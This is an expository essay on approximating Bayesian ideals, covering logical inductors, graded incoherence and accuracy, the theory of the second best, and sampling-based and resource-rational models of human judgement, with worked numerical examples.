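Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is no computable rule for how long one has to wait for a theorem's price to approach $1. Suppose a rule gave, for every sentence and every level below $1, such as 99 cents, a day after which the sentence's price would stay above that level if it were a theorem. One could then decide whether any sentence was a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a day on which the price was too low for a theorem. One of the searches would have to succeed, because the price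 of a sentence that can't be proved settles somewhere below $1. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems, at least for axioms strong enough to describe computer programs, so no such rule exists.

A better algorithm can't have every desirable property either. A reasoner that confirms more and more instances of a general claim, and in the limit all of them, should arguably become certain of it. Sawin and Demski proved in 2013 that no computable process can approach credences that satisfy this requirement, stay away from 0 and 1 on claims that can't be settled, and are at least weakly coherent, though all three requirements seem equally reasonable. Logical inductors give up the certainty about general claims.

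Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses its resources inefficiently and cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about, as doctors and mathematicians must do all the time. The early learning also applies to endless sequences of similar claims, not to a single sentence such as the Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis is provable, its price must eventually approach $1, but the theorems allow a price of 5 cents the day before the proof comes out.

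## What counts as close to the ideal, and whether closer is better

No bounded reasoner can carry out the full update, and no fast method comes reliably close to it on every problem. So people who call a judgement "approximately Bayesian" must mean something weaker, and they often don't say what. They might mean that it gives nearly the right probability, leads to nearly the same decisions, or obeys most of the same rules. A reasoner can get closer to the ideal in one of these ways while getting further from it in another.

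### Four meanings of "approximate"

Daoust (2024), in *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be*, distinguishes four things that approximating an ideal can mean.

- Closeness: the quantities that define the ideal are near their ideal values. If the right credence is 50%, then 45% is closer than 9%.
- Value: the outcome is worth nearly as much as the ideal one, for example in utility or accuracy.
- Features: the situation shares as many characteristics as possible with the ideal one.
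- Relationships: the situation keeps as many as possible of the proportions that hold in the ideal one.

Daoust illustrates the last two with a party. Ideally, 100 guests come and there is cake for 100. If nobody comes, baking cake for 100 copies a feature of the ideal party but wastes the cake. Keeping the ideal ratio of one slice per guest makes more sense, because it means baking none.

A credence closer to the ideal can also lead to a worse decision. In the medical example, treatment was worth 4 units to a patient with the condition and −1 unit to anyone else, so a doctor should treat if the credence is above 20%. Suppose the ideal credence is 21%. A doctor with a credence of 30% treats the patient, which is the right decision. A doctor with a credence of 15% is closer to the ideal but doesn't treat, which lowers expected utility by 0.05 units.

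That loss is small because the error in the doctor's credence limits it. If the right credence is p, the expected utility of treatment is 5p − 1. A doctor with credence q makes the wrong choice only if 20% lies between p and q, and then loses at most five times the gap between them. Moving closer to p can still make the decision worse, but only within that limit. Under the Brier score, the closer credence always has the better expected score, because reporting q instead of p raises the expected penalty by (q − p)².

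All this assumes that someone can work out p, which is often impossible. Philosophers have therefore mostly studied how far a person's credences are from being coherent instead, which one can sometimes measure without knowing the right answer to anything.

### Measuring incoherence

Someone with a credence of 0.7 in a claim A and 0.5 in its negation is incoherent, because the two should sum to 1 but sum to 1.2. *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions* (Staffel, 2015) compares several ways to measure such incoherence. One looks for coherent subsets among the credences. Others measure how much money a bookmaker could be sure of winning from the person, or how far the credences are from the nearest coherent ones.

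The betting measure needs a limit on the size of the bets, because otherwise the bookmaker could make the loss as large as they liked. If each ticket pays at most $1, this person will pay $1.20 for a pair of tickets on A and not-A that is sure to pay $1, and so will lose 20 cents for certain. De Bona and Staffel (*Updating Incoherent Credences*, 2021) explain that under this limit the largest sure loss always equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. Here that change is 0.2, which one could make by lowering both credences by 0.1 or one of them by 0.2.

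There are other distances, and *Settling the Unsettled*, Jackson's review of Julia Staffel's book on the subject, lists four that Staffel considers: the total change, the straight-line (Euclidean) distance, the largest change to any single credence, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Which of two people counts as more incoherent can depend on the distance used. Suppose two people have credences in ten unrelated claims and their negations. One person's credences sum to 1.04 for every pair, while the other's sum to 1.2 for one pair and to 1 for the rest.

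| Distance from coherence | Small fault in all ten pairs | Large fault in one pair |
|---|---|---|
| Total change | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Straight-line distance | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Largest single change | 0.02 | 0.10 |

The first person is more incoherent when measured by total change, but less incoherent by the other two measures. So anyone who says one reasoner is closer to coherence than another has to say which distance they mean and why it matters.

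### What a reasoner gains by becoming less incoherent

In 1996, Lyle Zynda compared coherence to a machinist's specification for a cylinder. No lathe makes a perfect cylinder, but the specification still matters because parts that come closer to it are better. The comparison only works if the benefits of coherence increase gradually as credences get closer to it. As Jackson explains, Staffel contrasts goods such as a dream job, where the runner-up gets nothing, with goods such as learning a language, where every bit of progress is useful. Staffel's *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) argues that rationality is like learning a language, because less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action.

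The person with credences of 0.7 and 0.5 can become coherent by moving to 0.6 and 0.4. The Brier scores below are totals for the two credences.

| Credence in A | Credence in not-A | Score if A is true | Score if A is false | Sure loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 20 cents |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 | 10 cents |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.72 | none |

Halfway to coherence, the person is already more accurate whether A is true or false, and has less to lose to a bookmaker.

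Pythagoras's theorem explains why. The two credences are the coordinates of a point on a plane. The coherent points lie on the line from (1, 0), the truth if A is true, to (0, 1), the truth if A is false. The Brier score is the squared distance from the person's point to whichever end of the line is the truth. Moving to the nearest point on the line means moving at a right angle to it, so the squared distance to both ends falls by the same amount, 0.02, which is the squared distance from the starting point to the line.

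De Bona and Staffel, in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (2017), prove a much more general version. For suitable measures of inaccuracy and incoherence, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always improve accuracy. One is to move straight towards the nearest coherent credences, and moving only part of the way also improves accuracy.

This result concerns one reasoner moving along one path. It doesn't show that the less incoherent of any two incoherent reasoners is better. Compare the person at 0.7 and 0.5 with someone at 0.10 and 0.92. The second person is much less incoherent, since their credences sum to 1.02. But if A is true, the second person is less accurate, scoring 1.66 to the first person's 0.34. De Bona and Staffel acknowledge that being more accurate and being less incoherent are compatible but not equivalent.

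Incoherence and accuracy are still connected for every such pair. In the example, the squared distance from coherence was exactly the improvement the person could have guaranteed. The same holds for proper scoring rules in general, as long as we measure distance by the divergence that belongs to the rule. A more incoherent reasoner therefore passes up more guaranteed accuracy. Concluding that this reasoner is worse requires a further principle, graded accuracy dominance, which holds that passing up more guaranteed accuracy is in some sense a greater fault.

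The principle has some appeal, but so far the support for it is mostly intuition. For example, someone who turns down a sure gain of $90 seems to choose worse than someone who turns down a sure gain of $1, even if the first ends up richer. If the principle is true, it still ranks people only by how incoherent they are. A conspiracy theorist can be perfectly coherent, and the person at 0.10 and 0.92 may have ignored strong evidence for A, which we couldn't tell from the measure of incoherence.

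### Which way to move

How a reasoner should become coherent also depends on their evidence. Konek (2022), in *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value*, describes Joshua, who knows that a coin has a 20% chance of landing heads but has a credence of 0.2 in both heads and tails. Moving to the nearest coherent credences, 0.5 in each, would improve his Brier score from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But because he knows the chances, he should instead keep his credence in heads at 0.2 and raise his credence in tails to 0.8.

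Suppose Joshua goes only halfway. Going halfway to 0.5 and 0.5 takes him to 0.35 and 0.35, where his expected score, using the true chances, is 0.545. Going halfway to 0.2 and 0.8 takes him to 0.2 and 0.5, where his expected score is better, at 0.41, but his actual score worsens to 0.89 if the coin lands heads. The first route guarantees an improvement, but a guarantee like this is not always worth having, because getting it means setting aside what Joshua knows about which outcome is likely.

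In one of Konek's examples, Joshua has to choose between two options. Both routes cut his sure loss from 60 cents to 30 cents, so they score the same on the betting measure. Konek concludes that it is a poor measure of how well credences guide action.

| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected utility at the true chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 4 | 3.8 |
| G | −1 | 6 | 4.6 |

G is the better choice for anyone whose credence in heads is below one third. Joshua's credence in heads supports choosing G, but his credence in tails is too low and supports choosing F. If he changes both credences to 0.5, both support F. No bookmaker can then exploit him, but he is certain to make the worse choice.

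Konek's remedy is to measure guidance directly, by averaging the utility lost by following the credence instead of choosing the best act, over the decisions the reasoner might face. Konek proves that under weak assumptions this average is a proper scoring rule. For credences in a claim and its negation, Konek also proves that some small step towards coherence is sure to improve both accuracy and guidance if the scoring rules used to measure them are similar enough. The Brier score is similar enough to both the log score and the spherical score, another proper rule, but the log and spherical scores are too different from each other. If someone with credences of 0.9 and 0.2 uses one of these for accuracy and the other for guidance, no step is sure to improve both.

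Konek doesn't fully defend the requirement that the rules be similar, so the case for approximate coherence still depends on an assumption, though a mild one for a reasoner who is content with the Brier score.

The example also suggests that coherence alone is the wrong target, because Joshua's credences should also match known chances. Jackson describes two strategies Staffel considers for handling several norms. The piecemeal strategy measures how far someone falls short of each norm and then combines the results. The bundle strategy measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy all the norms at once. For Joshua, those credences are 0.2 and 0.8, which is the right target. Staffel leans towards the bundle strategy.

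### When part of the ideal is out of reach

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved that when one of the conditions for an optimum cannot be met, it may be best to give up the other conditions as well. This theorem, the general theory of the second best, seems to undermine the idea of approximating an ideal.

Daoust illustrates this with quantities of apples, bananas and cherries, a, b and c. Welfare is ab + bc + ca, and the quantities have to satisfy

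a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1.

Welfare is highest, at about 1.218, with 0.577 of apples and 0.668 each of bananas and cherries. At this point, for apples and cherries, the ratio of the extra welfare from a little more of each equals the ratio of the amounts of the limit they use up. The same condition holds for bananas and cherries.

Now suppose that something like a tax on apples doubles the first ratio. The best welfare still available is about 1.108, with 0.328 of apples, 0.626 of bananas and 0.946 of cherries, which also breaks the second condition. Keeping the second condition requires equal amounts of bananas and cherries, and welfare would then be only about 1.097. The difference is small, but it refutes the idea that one should always preserve as many of the ideal relationships as possible.

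Daoust then applies the theorem to credences. Anna has credences a in A, b in B and c in not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that they have a 0.5 chance of both being true. Her distance from the ideal is

(ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)²,

where the first term measures how far she is from the known chance and the second how far she is from coherence. Daoust also assumes a limit on the combinations of credences she can have, ab + bc + ca = 1. She can still reach a distance of 0, with credences of about 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352. If a further constraint then breaks one of the conditions for this optimum, the best she can do is about 0.0198, with credences of 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235, and these break the other condition as well.

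This example's weakness is that neither constraint matches any recognisable human limitation. Daoust concedes that limits on memory or on the number of reasoning steps don't fit the theorem easily, and that the classical Bayesian requirements don't fit it either, because one either meets them or doesn't.

Daoust's *The Comparison Problem for Approximating Epistemic Ideals* gives a simpler case. Someone knows that P has a chance of 0.5 but can't get their credence in P below 0.6. Coherence would require a credence of 0.4 in not-P. But this person should stay incoherent, because a credence of 0.5 in not-P gives a lower (better) expected total Brier score, 0.51 rather than 0.52.

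This shows that satisfying as many requirements as possible can be the wrong policy, but not that getting closer to the ideal credences is wrong. The ideal credences here are (0.5, 0.5), and (0.6, 0.5) is closer to them than (0.6, 0.4) is. The closer point is also the better one because the Brier score is separable. Each credence adds its own term to the total, so an error in one doesn't change the best value for another. Daoust agrees that approximation is safe when the goal and the constraints are both separable.

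Hammerton and Patra, in *What is the Fallacy of Approximation?*, complain that philosophers have used the theorem to dismiss all reasoning by approximation, although it applies only to smooth functions that aren't separable. They compare two patients. One needs a rub for a sprained ankle and drops for dry eyes, and if the pharmacy has only one of these, the patient should take it. The other needs pill A for a heart condition and pill B for its debilitating side effects. If pill B is out of stock, taking pill A alone may be a bad idea.

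They add that getting closer to the ideal may also fail to help when the benefit jumps suddenly at a threshold. If a government matches retirement savings dollar for dollar up to $1,000, someone who can't save $1,000 should still save $900. But if it pays $1,000 only to people who save at least that much, saving $900 may earn them nothing.

Conditioning on evidence is often like the two pills. The ideal reasoner reads all the evidence and knows how the pieces depend on one another, but reading it all without knowing this can do harm. If the second positive result in the patient's file is only a copy of the first, a doctor who treats it as independent puts the probability of disease at 50% instead of 9%, and would have done better not to read it. The theory of the second best is therefore a weak objection to wanting credences closer to the ideal ones, but a better objection to copying the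 ideal reasoner's habits one at a time.

### Learning with incoherent credences

So far the evidence has stayed fixed. When new evidence arrives, conditioning can make a small incoherence much larger. Suppose someone has these credences:

- 0.06 in "A and B"
- 0.06 in "B but not A"
- 0.10 in B
- 0.90 in not-B

A person might have credence 0.06 in "A and B", 0.06 in "not-A and B", and 0.10 in B. The first two should sum to 0.10 but sum to 0.12, so a bookmaker offering bets that pay $1 could win 2 cents for certain. If the person then learns that B is true and follows the usual rule, they divide each of the first two credences by their credence in B. They now have credence 0.6 in A and 0.6 in not-A, and the sure loss has grown to 20 cents. If they had learned that B was false, the incoherence would have disappeared. How coherent they are after updating therefore depends partly on which evidence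 they happen to get.

De Bona and Staffel report that Babic has examined what happens when incoherent reasoners update in this way, and argued that the results count against telling people to approximate ideal credences. It does seem odd to rank two reasoners by their incoherence today if the ranking could reverse once both use the same rule to update on an ordinary piece of news.

De Bona and Staffel conclude the opposite, that incoherent reasoners need a different rule. In their example, Jane and Clara both start with credences of 0.4 in "A and B", 0.4 in "B but not A", 0.9 in B and 0.1 in not-B. Jane plans to have credences of 0.5 in A and 0.5 in not-A if she learns B, while Clara plans to have 0.3 and 0.7. Both plans lead to coherent credences, but Jane's clearly fits her starting point better. The rule they propose, tolerant conditionalization, explains why. It counts plans as part of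 a person's present credences and requires them to add as little incoherence as possible. Any planned credence in A between about 0.44 and 0.56 adds none, so the rule allows Jane's plan but not Clara's. For a coherent person, the rule is equivalent to ordinary conditioning.

This answers the objection, since the damage came from the rule for updating. But the new rule is hard to follow. A credence of 1 in a logical formula is coherent exactly when the formula has a solution, so a fast way of measuring anyone's incoherence would also solve satisfiability problems quickly. De Bona and Staffel say they are describing what makes an update good, not giving advice that people could follow directly. Jackson was disappointed that Staffel's book has the same limit, given that its aim was to say what rationality is for people who aren't ideal.

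### A counterpart with the same evidence

Measuring how far someone is from the ideal requires comparing them with an ideal reasoner who has the same evidence. A doctor who has seen one test result shouldn't have to match an ideal reasoner who has seen two. Daoust argues that in some common cases, no ideal reasoner could have the same evidence as the person being assessed.

One such case involves an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read about Linda, a philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and most judged her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is a mistake, known as the conjunction fallacy, because two things can't be more probable together than either is alone. Suppose you make this mistake, read the paper afterwards, and learn that you aren't ideally rational. You sensibly decide to trust your judgement of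 probabilities less and to ask experts more often. To judge how close this response is to the ideal, we would have to compare it with the response of an ideally rational counterpart who knows what you know, including that it isn't ideally rational. But the counterpart can't know that, because it's false.

Daoust considers four ways out and finds none satisfactory:

- Approximate the truth instead of the ideal reasoner. This gives up on explaining why Bayesian ideals matter.
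- Apply the idea only to coherence, which doesn't depend on evidence. Most Bayesian requirements do depend on it, including conditioning.
- Replace the counterpart with an adviser who knows all about your limitations. The adviser might well recommend a quick rule of thumb instead of conditioning.
- Leave out what people know about their own irrationality. One could then no longer say whether they had responded to it well.

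Daoust's conclusion is modest. Comparison with an ideal counterpart works in many cases, and Bayesian ideals need some other justification in the rest.

The third way out looks better than Daoust allows, at least if the question is how close someone's conclusions are to the right ones. Suppose a doctor knows that when she has felt 90% sure that a patient was ill, she has been right only 60% of the time. An ideal observer can know this about her without contradiction, and can treat her feeling of confidence as further evidence, like a reading from a faulty instrument. The observer's credence, perhaps 60%, is a standard for hers. The observer might also advise her to use a rule of thumb to reach her credence, but that advice doesn't change which credence is right.

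### Approximation algorithms and approximate rationality

Cognitive scientists often describe the mind as approximating Bayesian inference. Levy (2023) argues in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?* that even entirely successful models of this kind wouldn't show that people are approximately rational.

Levy's main example is how people judge whether a tower of blocks will fall. In one influential model, people estimate the blocks' positions and masses, allow for errors in what they see, and run a simplified simulation of what happens next. The model assumes they do this only once or a few times, whereas a physicist using the same method would run the simulation many times.

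Levy suggests that a process counts as an approximation if someone deliberately uses it in place of a full solution to save effort, or if it comes close to the correct answer, usually as close as one likes under stated conditions. The physicist's simulation meets both conditions. The mental simulation usually meets neither, since nobody is deliberately saving effort and a few runs can give an answer that is well off. Levy thinks people have mistakenly moved from claiming that a model of the mind contains an approximation algorithm to claiming that the mind approximates Bayesian inference.

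People also make mistakes in such tasks that no ideal reasoner would. In a 2020 experiment on intuitive physics, participants committed the conjunction fallacy, which is like judging a tower more likely to collapse with its red blocks landing in front than to collapse at all. Supporters of the model replied that people sometimes simulate only part of the scene. Levy accepts that this may explain the error, but it doesn't make the error rational.

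Levy is right about the inference. Knowing that an algorithm would give the correct answer after infinitely many runs doesn't tell us how accurate its answer is after three, just as the long-run guarantees of logical induction don't tell us how accurate its prices are on a given day. But people's answers could still be close to the ideal. Levy's first condition seems unnecessary, because 22/7 is close to π whether or not anyone uses it as a substitute. The second is a matter of degree, and whether a judgement meets it depends on the task.

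A fallacy can also be small. Someone with a credence of 0.30 that the tower will fall, and 0.35 that it will fall with the red blocks in front, has committed the conjunction fallacy, but their sure loss on $1 bets could be only 5 cents. With credences of 0.30 and 0.80, it would be 50 cents. Levy points out that the usual arguments for Bayesian norms don't cover procedures that merely approximate them. The results on approximate coherence partly fill that gap by showing that a smaller fault of this kind means a smaller sure loss.

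Levy also considers the reply that people are rational given their limited time and computing power. Levy thinks this changes the subject from what one should believe to how best to use one's resources, and that the full standard still applies in science, for example. To test whether people's answers come close to that standard, researchers need tasks where they can calculate the ideal credence and compare it with the credences people give.

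## Approximating a posterior with a few samples

In the model of block towers that Levy criticised, a person imagines one or a few outcomes for the tower and judges from those. Each imagined outcome is a sample from what the person believes. Statisticians often use samples when they can't calculate a posterior directly, but they usually draw hundreds or thousands. Some cognitive scientists think that people use far fewer, and that this explains several well-known errors of judgement.

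### Drawing hypotheses instead of adding them up

Suppose a driver has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel. The full Bayesian calculation goes through every possible traffic state and adds up the posterior probabilities of those in which the bridge is faster. Say the answer is 0.7. With posterior sampling, the driver instead imagines traffic states at random, each with a chance equal to its posterior probability, and counts how often the bridge is faster. In 1,000 draws, that happens about 700 times, give or take 15.

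The hard part is drawing states with the right chances. The posterior of a hypothesis h is P(h) P(e | h) / P(e), and the denominator, the normalising constant, is a sum over every hypothesis. Markov chain methods avoid this sum by moving between hypotheses in random steps. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm is one of them. In its simplest form, where a step from h to h′ is proposed as often as the reverse, it works like this:

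1. Start at any hypothesis h.
2. Pick a random change to it, giving h′.
3. Calculate the ratio of P(h′) P(e | h′) to P(h) P(e | h).
4. If the ratio is 1 or more, move to h′. Otherwise, move with a probability equal to the ratio, and stay at h if the move fails.
5. Repeat from step 2.

The normalising constant is the same for both hypotheses, so it cancels out of the ratio.

To see why this works, suppose the only hypotheses are that the bridge is faster and that the tunnel is, and that the prior times the likelihood is 0.07 for the bridge and 0.03 for the tunnel. At each step, the driver tosses a coin to decide whether to consider switching. A chain at the tunnel moves to the bridge with probability 1/2, and a chain at the bridge moves to the tunnel with probability 1/2 × 0.03/0.07, or 3/14. Once the chain has a 70% chance of being at the bridge, that chance stays the same, because moves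 in the two directions are equally likely (0.7 × 3/14 and 0.3 × 1/2 are both 0.15). A chain that starts at the tunnel has a 50% chance of being at the bridge after one step, 64% after two, 68% after three and 69.5% after four.

With two hypotheses, it would be easier to add 0.07 and 0.03 than to sample. The same sampling steps work for 10^30 hypotheses, but they may take a very long time. Suppose the earlier reasoner learns that "F or C" is true, where F has 100 variables and one solution, and C is far less probable than that solution. A chain that starts where C happened and changes one variable at a time has to hit the one combination in 10^30 that solves F before it can reach a state where C didn't happen. Until then, C happens in every sample and so appears certain, when it is very improbable. Sampling is therefore subject to the same hardness results as every other method.

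### Deciding from one sample

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, set this problem aside and assumed that people can draw samples from the right posterior. They asked how good decisions are when the samples are few. Let p be the posterior probability that the better-looking option is correct, and q the chance that most of the samples favour it. The decision is then right with probability

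qp + (1 − q)(1 − p),

because the person either picks the better-looking option and it turns out to be correct, or picks the other one and that turns out to be correct.

When p is 0.7 and the driver imagines the traffic once, q is also 0.7, so the driver is right 58% of the time (0.49 + 0.09). With three samples, q is the chance that at least two of them favour the bridge, which is 0.343 + 0.441, or 0.784. The driver is then right about 61% of the time (0.549 + 0.065). A driver who knows the full posterior always takes the bridge and is right 70% of the time.

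The best number of samples depends on how long each one takes. In the table below, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. Each sample takes a second, and acting on the decision takes either 5 or 20 seconds. The last three columns are averages over p, with all values between 0.5 and 1 treated as equally likely.

| Samples | Right when p = 0.7 | Right on average | Points per hour, 5-second action | Points per hour, 20-second action |
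|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 58% | 67% | 200 | 57 |
| 3 | 61% | 70% | 180 | 63 |
| 5 | 63% | 71% | 154 | 62 |
| 11 | 67% | 73% | 104 | 54 |
| Full posterior | 70% | 75% | – | – |

The first sample brings most of the benefit. One sample is best if acting takes less than 9 times as long as sampling, three are best up to 25 times, and five up to 49 times. The best number grows only with the square root of this ratio, so it stays small unless sampling is much faster than acting. Vul and colleagues also considered people who stop as soon as the samples clearly favour one option, and the best average number of samples was still low.

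They predicted that people would use more samples when more is at stake. To test this, they reanalysed 25 experiments in which participants repeatedly guessed which of two options would pay off. People in such experiments often choose an option about as often as it pays, as they would if they decided from one sample. In experiments with higher stakes, participants chose the better option more consistently, as if they were using more samples (a correlation of 0.61). The prediction assumes that participants' time is worth something outside the experiment. If everything a person did mattered ten times as much, the best number of samples would stay the same, because the time spent sampling would also be worth ten times as much.

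The case for few samples is weaker when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. Suppose a gamble has a 99% chance of winning 1 point and a 1% chance of losing 1,000. Its expected value is about −9 points, but someone who imagines ten outcomes will imagine no losses about nine times out of ten, and so accept the gamble. One textbook that Vul and colleagues cite recommends 2,500 samples or more where rare events matter.

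### Is one sample still Bayesian?

People's answers can match the posterior on average even if nobody's own answer does. In one study of how people learn categories, the proportion of participants who put each new item in a category closely matched the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all possible rules. But each participant seemed to use only one or a few rules. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei made a similar point about an experiment in which people predicted everyday quantities such as human lifespans. The predictions seemed optimal, but they were averages over many individuals. A simple heuristic that gave each individual only a small sample could produce approximately the same averages. In a passage that Vul and colleagues quote, Mozer and colleagues say they would have considered an account with 20 samples per person much the same as the Bayesian one, but that an account with two samples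 is different.

Which side is right depends on what "approximate" means. One sample comes fairly close to the full posterior in value, since it is right 67% of the time on average, compared with 75% for the full posterior. It does badly on closeness, because someone who reports the fraction of samples that favour the bridge can only report 0 or 1. When p is 0.7, this doubles the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.42. The reports of a crowd of such people would average to the right credence, but each person would still choose the wrong route 42% of the time.

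### Stopping the chain early

The chain that started at the tunnel favoured the tunnel for its first few steps. Statisticians call this period burn-in and usually discard its samples. In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman argue that people may do better to stop during burn-in. They argue that this could explain anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to the number they started from. Under mild conditions, the bias after i steps is at most M × r^i, where M depends on the starting point and r is less than 1. Each further step therefore tends to help less than the one before, but takes just as long.

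For example, people asked how long Mars takes to orbit the sun may start from the Earth's 365 days and adjust upwards. The right answer is 687 days. Suppose that each step removes a fifth of the remaining gap on average, and that a step is worth the effort only if it reduces the error by more than 20 days. A person should then keep adjusting only while the gap is more than 100 days, so someone who starts at 365 stops after six steps, at about 603. If a distraction doubles the effort of each step, the person stops after three, at about 522. Without the distraction, someone who starts at 100 days takes eight steps and stops at about 589, so a much worse anchor makes the final error only slightly larger.

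Lieder and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to people's average estimates of six quantities, including Mars's orbit and the freezing point of vodka. The model had one free parameter, the ratio of the penalty for a step to the penalty for an error, and its predictions of how far people adjust had a correlation of 0.95 with the data. In another experiment, some participants had to remember eight letters while making their estimates. The fitted ratio was 0.31 for them and 0.18 for the others, as expected if remembering the letters used up part of their capacity. However, the correlation is based on only six averages, and the model assumes that each ideal posterior is centred on the true answer, which may overstate what participants knew.

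Stronger evidence comes from two later experiments by Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017), which directly varied the penalties for taking time and making errors. People adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they had come up with the anchor themselves or been given it. These results don't explain why anyone would start from a random number, as participants did in a famous experiment with a wheel of fortune. *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2017) suggests that outside the laboratory, a number that someone asks about is usually a clue to the answer.

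### Correcting for a small sample

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain a different set of errors by how people turn samples into credences. Someone who remembers a single throw at a coconut shy, and remembers hitting the coconut, shouldn't conclude that they will always hit it. In their model, people treat the unknown probability as something to estimate, and start from a prior that favours neither outcome. The effect is the same as adding b imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the real count. If the underlying probability is p and the person draws N samples, the mean estimate is

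(Np + b) / (N + 2b).

With N = 10 and b = 1, a probability of 0.9 becomes 10/12, or 0.83, and a probability of 0.1 becomes 0.17. This would explain why people's estimates tend to avoid the extremes.

If all probabilities are equally likely beforehand, setting b to 1 is the best correction. For a single sample, it cuts the average squared error of the estimate from 1/6 to 1/18. But when the true probability is 0.9 and N is 10, the correction raises the expected squared error slightly, from 0.0090 to 0.0107.

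The correction also makes people's estimates incoherent. Suppose A has a probability of 0.10, and "A and B" has a probability of 0.09. With ten samples, the mean estimate for A is 0.17. Checking two claims at once takes more work, so in the model people may draw fewer samples of "A and B". With four samples, the mean estimate for "A and B" is 0.23, higher than the estimate for A. This is the conjunction fallacy, and here it results from a procedure that improves accuracy on average.

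Fintan Costello and Paul Watts propose instead that people count their samples but misread each one with probability d. The mean estimate is then (1 − 2d)p + d. If d = b/(N + 2b), this equals the Bayesian sampler's mean estimate, so we can't tell from average estimates of single events whether people are making a sensible correction or misreading their samples.

The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities. Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 9% are both, so 90% of frosty days are icy. With the earlier parameter values, the Bayesian sampler predicts a mean estimate of 0.83 for the chance that a frosty day is icy. The noise model predicts about 0.50, because nearly half of the days that people remember as frosty were not. Zhu and colleagues asked people about icy and frosty weather in one of two experiments, and their model fitted the average answers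 better. The assumed number of samples determined which model best fitted the spread of each individual's answers.

### Making the best use of limited resources

In these accounts, people accept some error to save time or effort. In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian defined when that is the right thing to do. A program is *bounded optimal* for a given machine and environment if no other program the machine can run would achieve higher expected utility in that environment. The definition assesses the whole program, so a bounded-optimal program can give poor answers to some questions. It also avoids the regress in which working out exactly how long to think itself takes thought, because a program can be the best one available without having worked that out.

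Lieder and Griffiths (2019), in *Resource-rational analysis*, apply the idea to people by treating human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources. In outline, the *resource-rational* procedure is the one that maximises

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation,

among all the procedures that the person's brain can carry out. Icard (2023), in *Resource Rationality*, stresses that such verdicts are conditional. They hold only relative to a stated view of what counts as a good outcome for the agent and of how limited the agent's abilities are.

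A resource-rational answer need not be close to the ideal one. A driver who acts on one sample may be making the best use of the time available and still be right in only 58% of cases.

### Why scarce computation would weaken evidence

Sampling is only one way to save effort. Zhu, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Computation-Limited Bayesian Updating*, derive an updating rule without assuming any particular algorithm. Let q₀ be the prior, L the likelihood and p the ideal posterior, which is proportional to q₀L. The reasoner wants credences q that are close to p, but pays a price for moving away from q₀. Zhu and colleagues measure both distances with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so the reasoner minimises

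D(q‖p) + λ D(q‖q₀),

where λ is the price of changing one's mind by one unit. The derivation has three steps.

1. Writing out both divergences and collecting the logarithms gives (1 + λ) Σ q log [q / r], where r = p^(1/(1+λ)) × q₀^(λ/(1+λ)).
2. Apart from a constant, this is (1 + λ) times the divergence of q from r, once r has been scaled to sum to 1. It is smallest when q equals the scaled r.
3. Replacing p with q₀L makes the two powers of q₀ add up to 1, which leaves

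q ∝ q₀ × L^(1/(1+λ)).

The rule reduces the weight of the evidence but leaves the prior at full weight. When λ is 0, it is Bayes' rule. When λ is 1, the reasoner takes the square root of every likelihood ratio. A positive result in the medical example then multiplies the odds by about 3.2 instead of 10, so the doctor's credence rises from 1% to 3% instead of 9%. The doctor would need a second positive result to reach 9%. In the experiments that Zhu and colleagues pooled, people gave the evidence a weight of 0.47 and the prior a weight of 0.90, which is roughly what the rule predicts.

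The exact rule depends on how one measures distance. If one reverses both divergences, the best q is a weighted average of the prior and the ideal posterior, and with λ = 1 the doctor's credence is 5%. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the Kullback–Leibler divergence may not be the right measure. The more general prediction, that people stay closer to their priors when computation takes effort, doesn't depend on the measure.

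### Can a cost excuse any error?

A doctor who responds to the positive test with a credence of 5% is following the computation-limited rule perfectly if λ is 0.4, and so is one who says 2% if λ is 2.3. Any answer between the prior and the ideal posterior fits the rule for some value of λ. If researchers can also choose the algorithm, the utilities and the kind of cost after seeing the data, they can probably make almost any behaviour look optimal.

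In *A Topological Learning Theoretic Justification for Bounded Rational Analysis*, Fleig-Goldstein (2026) accepts that if anything in a person's psychology that impairs performance counts as a constraint, then everyone is resource-rational by definition, and no observation could show otherwise. Fleig-Goldstein sees this as an advantage because it leaves open only which constraints people have. On this view, researchers should start with as few constraints as possible and add another only when the data require it, because models with fewer constraints are easier to refute.

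This is a reasonable way to discover people's limits, but it makes the claim that their errors are rational untestable. To test that claim, researchers have to specify the limits before they look at the errors. One way is to measure the number of samples separately. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes estimating it from how much a person's answers vary when they judge the same thing repeatedly. In the Bayesian sampler, N = 10 with b = 1 and N = 100 with b = 10 both turn 0.9 into 0.83 on average, but repeated answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.08 in the first case and 0.025 in the second. Researchers could then use the value of N from one task to predict a person's errors in another, without adjusting anything.

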